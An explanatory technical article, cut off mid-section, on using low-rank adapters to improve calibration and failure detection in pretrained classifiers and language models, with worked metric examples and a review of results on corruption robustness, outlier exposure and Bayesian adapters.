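# Low-rank adapters for calibration and failure handling in pretrained networks: what they cost and whether they can be combined

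## Low-rank adapters, kinds of failure and measures of reliability

A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra numbers that a developer trains alongside a large neural network while leaving the network's own weights unchanged. The network has usually been pretrained, meaning already trained on a broad collection of text or images. Developers used to adapt such a network to a new purpose by fine-tuning it, which meant training all of its weights a little further and storing a second full-sized copy. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the low-rank alternative for language models, and *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews its spread to image, speech and scientific models.

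Most developers train adapters to make a network better at some task. Some researchers train them to make a network more reliable, so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy or it rejects inputs it would probably get wrong. Because each adapter is small, one could train a separate adapter for each kind of failure and then average them, add them together or switch between them. Whether that works is mostly a question for experiments, but it also depends on what "more reliable" means, and the usual measures of reliability do not all measure the same thing.

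### The adapted layer

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices. A layer with weight matrix W takes a list of v numbers, x, and returns a list of u numbers, Wx. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to W:

z = (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

Here A has r rows and v columns, and B has u rows and r columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank, often 4 or 8. A maps the layer's v inputs to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to the u outputs. The adapter can therefore change the layer's output only along the r directions given by the columns of B, however long training runs. W stays frozen during training, and the network of frozen weights is called the base model.

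Hu and colleagues start A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour. If both started at zero, neither would change during training, because the gradient for B contains the factor Ax and the gradient for A contains the factor B. They also multiply BAx by α/r, where α is a constant, which reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank r changes. They set α to the first rank they try and keep it fixed. The equation often omits this factor because B can absorb it.

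A has r × v entries and B has u × r, so the adapter has r(u + v) parameters, compared with uv weights in the full matrix. A layer of 768 by 768, a common width in mid-sized networks, has 589,824 weights, and a rank-4 adapter adds 4 × 1,536 = 6,144, about 1%. For a square layer of width d the share is 2r/d, so it falls as layers get wider. The share is 0.4% with rank 8 and a width of 4,096, the figures that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as its illustration. Some variants freeze A at its random starting values and train only B, which halves the trainable count in the 768 example to 3,072. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that this need not hurt performance.

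Low-rank adapters reduce storage the most. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 on two matrices in each attention block. A hundred adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes. Training computation falls far less because every example still has to pass through the whole base model; they measured a 25% speedup.

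After training, a developer can fold the adapter into the network by computing W + BA once and storing it in place of W. The network keeps its original shape and speed, and subtracting BA recovers the base model. Alternatively, the developer can keep BA separate and compute BAx alongside Wx. This adds a little arithmetic for every input but lets inputs in the same batch use different adapters or none. A folded adapter acts on every input, including the ordinary ones that the base model already handled well.

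### Sources of failure

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into apes and bears. The classifier can misclassify an ordinary photograph of a bear, much like those in its training set. Every classifier makes some errors on familiar inputs like this one.

The classifier can also go wrong because the photograph is blurred or shows a breed of ape that was absent from training. This is called covariate shift. The input looks different, but "ape" is still the right answer and one the classifier can give. If the photograph shows a meerkat or a house number, no answer the classifier can give is correct. This is called semantic shift, and the only good response is to decline to answer.

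Language models can also fail in a way that fits neither description well. A user may supply documents and ask a question that the documents do not answer. The question and the documents may each look normal, since the problem is the mismatch between them, and one more page might make the question easy. A model that answers anyway is making something up or using knowledge from its training that the user did not ask for.

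Image researchers define failure detection to cover the first three sources. A detector should accept correct predictions and reject both misclassified inputs and any input from an unknown class. It should therefore accept a blurred ape that the classifier labels "ape". Researchers working on out-of-distribution detection often test instead whether the input came from somewhere other than the training data. Jaeger and colleagues object that this scores a detector against an outlier label when its stated purpose is to catch wrong answers. The objection seems right under covariate shift, since the classifier gets many shifted inputs right and rejecting those only discards correct predictions.

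*TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) uses the phrase "reliability knowledge" for what an adapter acquires when it is trained against one of these sources. The phrase covers any change in weights that produces better confidence or better rejection. An adapter for semantic shift, for example, changes the weights so that confidence falls on inputs from unknown classes. The phrase can mislead because the adapter contains no list of unfamiliar objects or other separate store of facts.

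### Measuring confidence

A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The largest probability is the usual measure of confidence. Although crude, it was the best method overall in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, which covered many datasets and kinds of shift.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the disagreement by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gap in each group, weighted by the group's size:

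ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true answer. It grows very fast when a model is confident and wrong. Most classifiers minimise NLL in training, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traces overconfidence partly to this. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence.

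Other measures concern rejection, in which a system accepts predictions that score above a chosen threshold and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among those accepted.

- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.
- FPR95 is the share of failures that slip through when the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions.
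- AURC is the risk averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Papers often multiply it by 1,000.

Ten invented predictions from a two-class classifier make these concrete. The last column gives the error rate among all predictions down to that row.

| Rank | Confidence | Outcome | Rescaled confidence | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.745 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0.735 | 0 |
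| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0.725 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | 0.715 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.91 | right | 0.705 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.89 | right | 0.695 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.87 | right | 0.685 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.85 | wrong | 0.675 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.83 | right | 0.665 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.81 | wrong | 0.655 | 0.300 |

ECE is computed here with groups of width 0.1. The five predictions above 0.9 have mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.8, a gap of 0.15. The five below 0.9 have mean confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.6, a gap of 0.25. Each group holds half the predictions, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20. NLL is 0.68.

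For AUROC, count pairs. Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. Three right predictions outrank the error at rank 4, six outrank the error at rank 8 and seven outrank the error at rank 10, which gives 16/21, or 0.76. Accepting at least 95% of the right predictions here means accepting all seven, down to rank 9, and two of the three errors come along, so FPR95 is 0.67. AURC is the mean of the last column, 0.153. (Published code often interpolates between the points and gets a slightly different number.)

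The rescaled column halves each confidence's distance from 0.5. Mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.70, which equals the accuracy. The gap in each group shrinks to 0.075, so ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.075, and NLL drops to 0.59. But the order of the ten predictions does not change, so the pair comparisons and every entry in the last column stay the same, as do AUROC, FPR95 and AURC. Any strictly increasing rescaling leaves these three measures unchanged because, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) points out, accuracy at each level of coverage depends only on the ranking.

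A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to reject. One that assigned confidence 0.7 to all ten predictions would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC doesn't account for the number of errors, so a training method that adds a few easily spotted mistakes can improve its score while making the classifier worse. AURC does account for accuracy, which is why Jaeger and colleagues prefer it, but this also means that AURC figures from test sets with different shares of failures are not comparable. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. In the table, for example, the single error at rank 4 contributes 0.110 of the total 0.153, and an error at rank 1 would count 29 times as much as an error at rank 10. Their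 alternative divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of by the accepted ones, which reduces that ratio to 10. Most of the work on adapters for failure detection still reports AURC, so small differences in it deserve some caution.

### Calibration and failure detection in practice

In real networks, better calibration can come with worse detection of errors. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested several training methods known to improve calibration. One was mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, mixup reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 4.14% to 2.97%. But AUROC for spotting misclassified images fell from 90.8% to 86.9%, and AURC (times 1,000) rose from 9.9 to 15.1. Label smoothing, which trains towards slightly softened labels,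 did worse still, with an AUROC of 81.9%.

Their explanation is that these methods fix average overconfidence partly by lowering the confidence of correct predictions, so the confidence values of correct and wrong predictions overlap more. The harm to failure detection varies by method. Focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, cut ECE to 1.60% on the same network and left AUROC almost unchanged. Better calibration therefore does not have to hurt failure detection, but one cannot be inferred from the other.

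Methods applied after training can show the same split. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that a form of histogram binning gave the best calibration of the methods compared but lowered AUROC in most cases. Histogram binning gives every prediction in a group the same confidence, so predictions within a group can no longer be ranked. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) finds that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs make correct predictions on familiar inputs underconfident, which makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch. Combining adapters may run into the same problem, since an adapter that helps with one source of failure may make another worse.

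Which goal matters depends on the use. If a doctor reads "80%" off a screen, predictions with that score should be right 80% of the time. Only the ranking matters when a program sends the least confident fifth of cases to a human, and Jaeger and colleagues note that one can set the threshold on held-out data without calibration.

### Temperature scaling, the cheap baseline

Temperature scaling is an alternative to any adapter trained for calibration, and it takes very little compute. It divides all the logits by one positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers confidence, while a T below 1 sharpens them. The developer picks the T that minimises NLL on held-out labelled examples, which is a convex problem in one variable. Guo and colleagues solved it in about ten iterations, a fraction of a second. The largest logit stays the largest, so predictions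 and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that leaves predictions unchanged.

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, an image set with a hundred classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network from 5.48% to 1.86%. Matrix scaling applies a full linear map to the logits, which takes about 10,000 parameters for a hundred classes. Fitted on the same CIFAR-100 validation images, it raised ECE to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues concluded that any calibration method with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small validation set. That claim was too strong, since Mattei and Loureiro cite later work in which carefully regularised matrix scaling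 is competitive. Overfitting is still a fair concern for adapters, which reach tens of thousands of parameters after two or three layers.

Temperature scaling can also fail when the held-out set is small. If the set contains no errors, the best temperature T shrinks towards zero, and scaling makes the model more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1 as a simple safeguard.

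With two classes, temperature scaling is a strictly increasing rescaling of confidence, so it doesn't change AUROC or AURC. With three or more classes, it can change both, because it can change how inputs rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, whose logits are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so their order flips. The paper argues that this matters only for a vanishingly small set of inputs whose scores tie at the chosen temperature. That seems to undercount the affected inputs, because any pair whose scores cross between T = 1 and the chosen temperature changes order, even if the two don't tie at the chosen temperature. Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence from experiments, in which a temperature fitted on validation data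 slightly harmed failure detection, and even the best temperature chosen on the test data brought a negligible gain.

The method also applies to language models, with the next word or the answer to a question in place of the class. Mattei and Loureiro report that these models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining but tend to lose that calibration through reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, so they often have miscalibration that a temperature could correct.

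On familiar data, lowering ECE is therefore not enough to justify an adapter's thousands of parameters, because a single temperature fitted in under a second may do the same. The adapter has to beat the tempered base model on ECE or NLL, reorder predictions so that failures rank last, or get more answers right. It could also justify its parameters by staying calibrated where a fixed temperature does not. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples and the eventual inputs come from the same distribution, and covariate and semantic shift both break that assumption.

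## Training one adapter for corrupted images and another for unknown classes

A temperature fitted on familiar images does not change when a fogged lens distorts the input (covariate shift) or a new kind of object appears (semantic shift). Zhu and Zhang train an adapter for each case. One learns from distorted copies of the training images and is meant to make the classifier more accurate under covariate shift. The other learns from images outside the classifier's classes and is meant to lower confidence under semantic shift. They then merge the two, but even before merging, an adapter trained against one source of failure can make the classifier worse in other respects.

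Their main base model is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They freeze it, add rank-4 adapters and train them for ten epochs, with a learning rate (the step size of training) that starts at 0.001 and decays along a cosine curve. They also use a larger ResNet-50 on subsets of ImageNet, and ViT-B16, a transformer that processes an image as 16-by-16-pixel patches. The transformer's learning rate starts at 0.03. They train only B in every adapter, so a developer can store the random seed that produced A instead of A itself.

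The corrupted test images are CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, frost and JPEG compression, at three levels of severity. Images of unknown classes come from six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhu and Zhang average their scores over the 90 pairings of corruption and dataset. They assume that a developer has none of the test images in advance, so both adapters must train on substitutes.

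### Substitutes for corrupted images

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to make substitutes for corrupted images. The method makes three distorted versions of a training image, applying one to three random operations to each, such as a small rotation or a sideways shift. It averages the three versions pixel by pixel with random weights, then blends the result with the original. Blending keeps the image recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can make it unrecognisable. Networks tend to memorise the distortions they train on, so the method leaves out every operation that overlaps with the test corruptions, including noise, blur and changes of brightness or contrast.

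Running the program twice gives two altered copies, x₁ and x₂. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities for an image and y is its true class, training minimises

L = −ln p_y(x) + λ · JS(p(x), p(x₁), p(x₂))

Here −ln p_y(x) is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image, and λ sets the weight of the rest. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. With m as their average,

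JS = ⅓ [KL(p(x) ‖ m) + KL(p(x₁) ‖ m) + KL(p(x₂) ‖ m)]

where KL(p ‖ m) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / mₖ). Suppose a two-class network gives the right class probability 0.9 on the original and 0.7 and 0.5 on the copies. The average is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0 and 0.087, and JS is 0.068. If all three predictions were 0.7, JS would be zero.

JS can also be read as the information that a class sampled from one of the three predictions, chosen at random, gives about which prediction was chosen. It therefore cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.1, however strongly the predictions disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues give a looser bound, the logarithm of the number of classes. JS doesn't use the label, so it is zero when all three predictions are identical, even if they are wrong, and only the classification loss penalizes wrong predictions for being wrong.

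Hendrycks and colleagues trained whole networks this way. On corrupted images, the average error across four architectures fell from 29.0% to 12.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 55.6% to 38.3% for CIFAR-100.

### Substitutes for unknown classes

For the other adapter Zhu and Zhang use outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. It adds to the training data a large collection of images x′ that belong to none of the classifier's K classes, and minimises

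L = −ln p_y(x) + λ · H(U, p(x′)), with H(U, p) = −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ

H is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution U. Its minimum is ln K, reached when each of the K classes gets probability 1/K. With 100 classes, the minimum is 4.61. If a network gives one class probability 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, H is 6.83, so training pushes that class's probability down. Zhu and Zhang write the term as a KL divergence from uniform, which is also lowest when all classes are equally probable.

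The outliers need not resemble the unknown classes that turn up later. Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs of natural scenes as outliers for a house-number classifier, and it became better at rejecting emojis. But the outliers must be real and varied. When they used training images with added noise instead, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed only to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved. The outliers must also include no images of the known classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, lists finding outliers and carefully removing such images among the method's practical burdens.

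Fine-tuning all weights for ten epochs with outlier exposure raised AUROC for unknown classes from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ, the weight on the outlier loss, to 0.5 for images because this had a negligible effect on classification accuracy. They measured that effect on ordinary test images, not corrupted ones.

### Results for each adapter alone

The table gives Zhu and Zhang's results for ResNet-18 at the mildest severity. Accuracy is measured on corrupted images of known classes and is well below the 95% or so that a ResNet-18 usually reaches on clean CIFAR-10 images. The "right v. wrong" column covers the same images, while "known v. unknown" compares them with images of unknown classes. The last column combines both sources of failure. All figures are percentages except AURC, which is multiplied by 1,000.

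| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | AURC, known classes | AUROC, right v. wrong | AUROC, known v. unknown | AURC, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No adapter | 87.86 | 35.33 | 88.61 | 86.24 | 56.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | AugMix adapter | 90.53 | 18.05 | 90.47 | 87.88 | 36.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier adapter | 87.38 | 32.67 | 89.89 | 96.06 | 43.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | No adapter | 66.08 | 134.63 | 84.74 | 69.44 | 163.66 |
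| CIFAR-100 | AugMix adapter | 70.48 | 102.55 | 84.52 | 75.39 | 141.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier adapter | 63.96 | 147.07 | 83.69 | 82.41 | 147.40 |

Each adapter does best on the task it was trained for. On CIFAR-100 the AugMix adapter adds 4.4 points of accuracy on corrupted images, and the outlier adapter adds 13 points of AUROC for unknown classes. Both lower the AURC over all failures.

On CIFAR-100, the AugMix adapter lowers AURC on known classes by about a quarter because the network makes fewer errors. AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones doesn't improve on CIFAR-100, but it rises by almost two points on CIFAR-10.

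Some of the gain on CIFAR-100 may come from the extra training rather than from AugMix. Zhu and Zhang also trained adapters with three unrelated losses, RegMixUp, CRL and LogitNorm. All three raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.1 to 1.5 points and AUROC for unknown classes by about 3 or 4 points. Compared with those adapters, the AugMix adapter gains about 3 points of accuracy and only 2 to 3 points of AUROC for unknown classes. The outlier adapter's loss of accuracy looks slightly larger by the same comparison, at more than 3 points. The comparison is a rough control at best, because the three losses changed little on CIFAR-10.

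Most of the harm comes from the outlier adapter, which lowers accuracy by half a point on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 it also makes ordinary misclassifications harder to detect. The AugMix adapter improves AUROC for unknown classes on both datasets, probably because the network becomes more confident on corrupted images of known classes, which makes them easier to distinguish from images of unknown classes.

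The ResNet-50 results are similar in direction. Zhu and Zhang sampled 200 or 500 ImageNet classes, used an equal number of other ImageNet classes as outliers, and tested with mild frost as the only corruption. With 500 classes, AURC over all failures fell from 268.4 to 236.3 with the AugMix adapter but only to 265.1 with the outlier adapter.

Zhu and Zhang do not report ECE, so the evidence that these adapters could improve calibration comes from experiments with fully trained networks. AugMix lowered calibration error on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In the outlier exposure paper, Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding outlier exposure to temperature scaling lowered calibration error on test sets that included unknown classes. Repeating that comparison with an adapter would take little compute.

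### Size, rank and full fine-tuning

Zhu and Zhang state that their adapters increase the number of parameters by less than 1%, but their own counts support this only for the transformer.

| Base model | Base parameters | Adapter parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.2871 million | 0.0275 million | 9.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 10.91 million | 0.25 million | 2.3% |
| ViT-B16 | 81.89 million | 0.21 million | 0.26% |

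ResNet-20 has the largest share because, despite its name, it is a much smaller network than ResNet-18, with layers at most 64 channels wide. The adapter counts cover "all LoRA modules", which might include the untrained A matrices, or both adapters. If they include A, counting only B would roughly halve the shares, to 4.8% for ResNet-20 and 1.1% for ResNet-18. If they also cover both adapters, counting only one would halve the shares again, to 2.4% and 0.6%. A quarter of a million parameters is small in any case, though temperature scaling needs only one.

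The rank hardly matters over the range Zhu and Zhang tried. On CIFAR-100, AURC over all failures was 131.1 at rank 2, 129.6 at rank 4 and 128.2 at rank 8. On CIFAR-10, it was 29.3, 28.7 and 28.5. These figures come from the merged model, so one adapter alone may still need a higher rank than the other.

Training only B also raises AURC only slightly. For the merged model, AURC on CIFAR-100 was 129.6 with A fixed and 127.5 with both matrices trained, and on CIFAR-10 it was 28.7 and 28.1. Zhu and Zhang justify fixing A with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection to fewer dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points, but these results support the choice much better than the lemma does. For 50,000 points, the size of the CIFAR training sets, the lemma's standard form needs about 520 dimensions to guarantee that squared distances stay within 50%, and these adapters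 project to four.

The loss from training an adapter instead of all the weights is easier to see with AugMix. On CIFAR-100 at the mildest severity, full fine-tuning reduced AURC over all failures from 163.7 to 133.7, and the adapter reduced it to 141.2. The adapter achieved about three quarters of the improvement with roughly 2% of the parameters. At the next severity, full fine-tuning reduced AURC from 218.3 to 146.8, and the adapter reduced it to 158.1, which is 84% of the improvement. A developer who wants to store several versions, or to return to the original network, may well accept this loss.

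The transformer results are harder to interpret, because the adapter has to fit a network with general pretraining to CIFAR-100 as well as make it more reliable. At the mildest severity, full fine-tuning gave an AURC of 49.2, an adapter with the ordinary classification loss 51.7, and an adapter with AugMix 46.1. Zhu and Zhang do not report full fine-tuning with AugMix for the transformer, so the last figure shows that AugMix helps the adapter but is little evidence of how adapters compare with full fine-tuning. A linear probe, which trains only a new final layer, had an AURC of 98.9, about twice as high as the others, presumably because it makes many more errors. It ranks those errors nearly as well as the plain adapter does, with an AUROC of 90.0% against 91.3%.

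### Why training on outliers costs accuracy on corrupted images

A blurred photograph of an ape and a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal can look alike to a classifier, since neither quite matches the training images. Zhu and Zhang argue that AugMix pulls shifted images towards the centre of their class, while outlier exposure pushes unfamiliar images away from every class centre. Where the two groups overlap, the two losses push images in opposite directions.

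They add that the best rule for catching misclassifications is to reject images whose largest class probability is low, while the best rule for catching unknown classes is to reject images with a low ratio p(x | known) / p(x | unknown), which are unlikely among known classes compared with unknown ones. If leopards and jaguars are both known classes, a picture halfway between the two has a low largest probability but a high ratio, so only the first rule would reject it. Training one confidence value for both tasks brings the scores of right and wrong answers closer together.

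Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, turn the overlap into a theorem. For a classifier that rejects on its largest probability, they prove

E ≥ C − √2 · mean[√(H − ln K)] − 2d

E is the average classification loss on corrupted images, H is the cross-entropy to uniform on images of unknown classes, and C is a constant. The quantity d measures how far apart the two kinds of image are for this family of classifiers, defined as the largest amount by which two classifiers in the family can disagree more on corrupted images than on images of unknown classes. When outlier exposure succeeds, H approaches ln K and the middle term disappears, which raises the lower bound on E to C − 2d. If d is small, a classifier that rejects unknown classes well must therefore have some loss on corrupted images.

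But nothing guarantees that d is small. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a large d makes the bound trivial, but argue that unknown classes are so varied that some will always resemble shifted images of known ones. Their proof implies that with one true label per image and 100 classes, C is at most 0.98, so the bound falls to zero once d reaches 0.49, on a scale that goes up to 1. With a flexible network, d could easily exceed that. The theorem shows how the conflict can arise, but experiments are needed to measure its size.

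Some of those experiments found a large effect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with and without outlier exposure, using λ = 0.5 and three random seeds. They tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of the same classes from STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these shifted images by more than 10%. It improved detection of unknown classes on most of their test sets, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look nothing like the outliers.

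Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network with outlier exposure and measured its accuracy on clean and noisy images separately. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 80.2% on clean images, but from 56.0% to 45.5% on images with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, it barely changed on clean images but fell from 87.4% to 72.6% on noisy ones. On 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy on noisy images stayed at 74.8%, but AUROC for unknown classes rose by only 2 points, compared with 15 on CIFAR-100.

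Zhu and Zhang's outlier adapter lost only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues lost more than 10%. Most of this difference must come from something other than the adapter, perhaps the outliers or the test images, because Zhu and Zhang also trained a whole ResNet-18 from scratch with outlier exposure, and it lost only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it lost 3.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the adapter. The adapter may therefore reduce the loss a little, since a rank-4 change to a frozen network can do only limited damage.

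The outlier adapter's accuracy losses in the table are probably small partly because the corruption was mild. Zhu and Zhang report accuracy only at severity 1, and their other results for outlier exposure get worse as severity rises. On CIFAR-100, the AURC over all failures was 147.4 for the outlier adapter and 141.2 for the AugMix adapter at severity 1, and 259.4 and 177.7 at severity 3. The accuracy losses may also be larger on badly corrupted images, so it is worth measuring accuracy on such images before relying on the table.

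The usual weight on the outlier loss, λ, also seems much too high for a system that will receive corrupted images. In separate runs on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues varied λ and measured both the error on noisy images and FPR95 for unknown classes.

| λ | Error on noisy images | FPR95, unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% |
| 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% |
| 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% |
| 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% |
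| 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% |

Reducing the weight from the usual 0.5 to 0.0005 gave 91% of the improvement in detection with 45% of the added error. The difference would hardly have shown on clean images.

Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on the corruption. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disputes the assumption that a classifier should generalise to every covariate shift. Corruptions range from harmless ones to artefacts that make the task impossible, and predictions on the worst of them should be discarded. That seems correct, and failure detection already allows for it. But it doesn't justify the accuracy that outlier exposure loses on shifted images the classifier used to get right.

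Accuracy and detection do not generally conflict. Li and colleagues compared 54 pretrained networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were usually better at detecting unknown classes. The two conflict only when a network is trained to be unsure of its class probabilities on a wide range of images and then uses those same probabilities to classify.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the network a separate measure of how unfamiliar an input is. The network's outputs set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The average of that distribution is the prediction, and its spread is the rejection score. They train the network to increase the spread on outliers while keeping the entropy of the average prediction unchanged. On CIFAR-100, this gave an AUROC of 95.2% for unknown classes, as good as outlier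 exposure, and accuracy on noisy images stayed at 56.3%.

Adding the same entropy constraint to ordinary outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 restored accuracy on noisy images to 87.4% but raised FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%, as expected when the same probabilities are used both to classify images and to detect unknown classes. These experiments all used full fine-tuning. An obvious next experiment would be to train a rank-4 adapter with the separate score. If that worked, merging would have less conflict to resolve.

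## Calibrating a language model through uncertainty in its adapter weights

Each of Zhu and Zhang's image adapters ends training as one fixed set of weights. Several methods for language models instead learn a probability distribution over adapter weights, then average the predictions of adapters drawn from it. They aim mainly to reduce overconfidence, and researchers have tested them mostly on multiple-choice questions. Confidence there is the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling so that the options sum to one. (A later section covers adapters that train a model to state its confidence in words or numbers.)

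### Overconfidence after training on little data

An adapter with millions of parameters soon gets nearly all of a few hundred training questions right, and further training then mainly raises its confidence. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One task, WinoGrande-S, has 640 training sentences, each with a blank and two candidates to fill it. With plain LoRA, the model chose correctly 68.0% of the time, but its ECE was 30.8%, almost as large as its error rate of 32%. It must therefore have been nearly certain of most answers, right or wrong. Its NLL was 2.75, much worse than the 0.69 (ln 2) it would have scored by always giving both candidates probability 0.5.

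More training data improves calibration. WinoGrande-M poses the same kind of question with about four times as many training sentences, and ECE there was 24.9%. But training longer on the same data makes calibration worse. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model, on two tasks and found that calibration kept getting worse even while task scores improved.

With so few examples, many different adapters fit the training data about equally well but can give different answers to new questions. Ordinary training keeps only one of these adapters.

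### Averaging over adapters

Write θ for the adapter's weights and D for the training data. Bayes' rule gives each possible adapter a probability,

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

where p(D | θ) is high for adapters that fit the data, and p(θ), the prior, typically favours small weights. The result is the posterior distribution. The prediction for a new question x averages over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ)

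The sum runs over S adapters sampled from the posterior, all attached to the same base model. They come from one training run, unlike the members of an ensemble, which are trained independently.

Suppose three sampled adapters give these probabilities to option A in two questions with two options each.

| | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
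| Second question | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

Adapter 1 alone is more confident about the second question than the first. The average is much less confident about the second, because adapter 3 gives option B a higher probability than option A. If B is right, NLL on that question falls from −ln 0.03 = 3.51 with adapter 1 to −ln 0.31 = 1.17 with the average. If A is right, it rises from 0.03 to 0.37, a much smaller change.

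Temperature scaling could not have reversed the order of these two questions, because each has only two options. Averaging can therefore improve failure detection as well as calibration if the sampled adapters disagree most where the model is wrong. Most experiments report only accuracy, ECE and NLL, so there is little evidence on whether the adapters disagree in this way.

Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how uncertain a prediction is. For the second question, the averaged prediction has entropy 0.62, while the three separate predictions have a mean entropy of 0.32. The remaining 0.30 comes from disagreement between the adapters, and researchers call it epistemic uncertainty. It is the same Jensen–Shannon divergence that AugMix uses, computed across sampled adapters instead of altered images.

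Averaging the adapters' predictions gives a highest probability no greater than the mean of their individual highest probabilities, so it helps an overconfident model but would make an underconfident one worse. It also usually takes one pass through the model per sampled adapter, and a developer cannot fold it into W, because averaging predictions is not the same as averaging weights.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over millions of weights. The methods below differ mainly in the simpler distribution they put in its place.

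### Fitting the distribution after training or during it

Laplace-LoRA, the method of *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, starts from an ordinary trained adapter with weights θ̂. It treats the log of the posterior as quadratic near θ̂, which makes the posterior a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance

Σ = (H + λI)⁻¹

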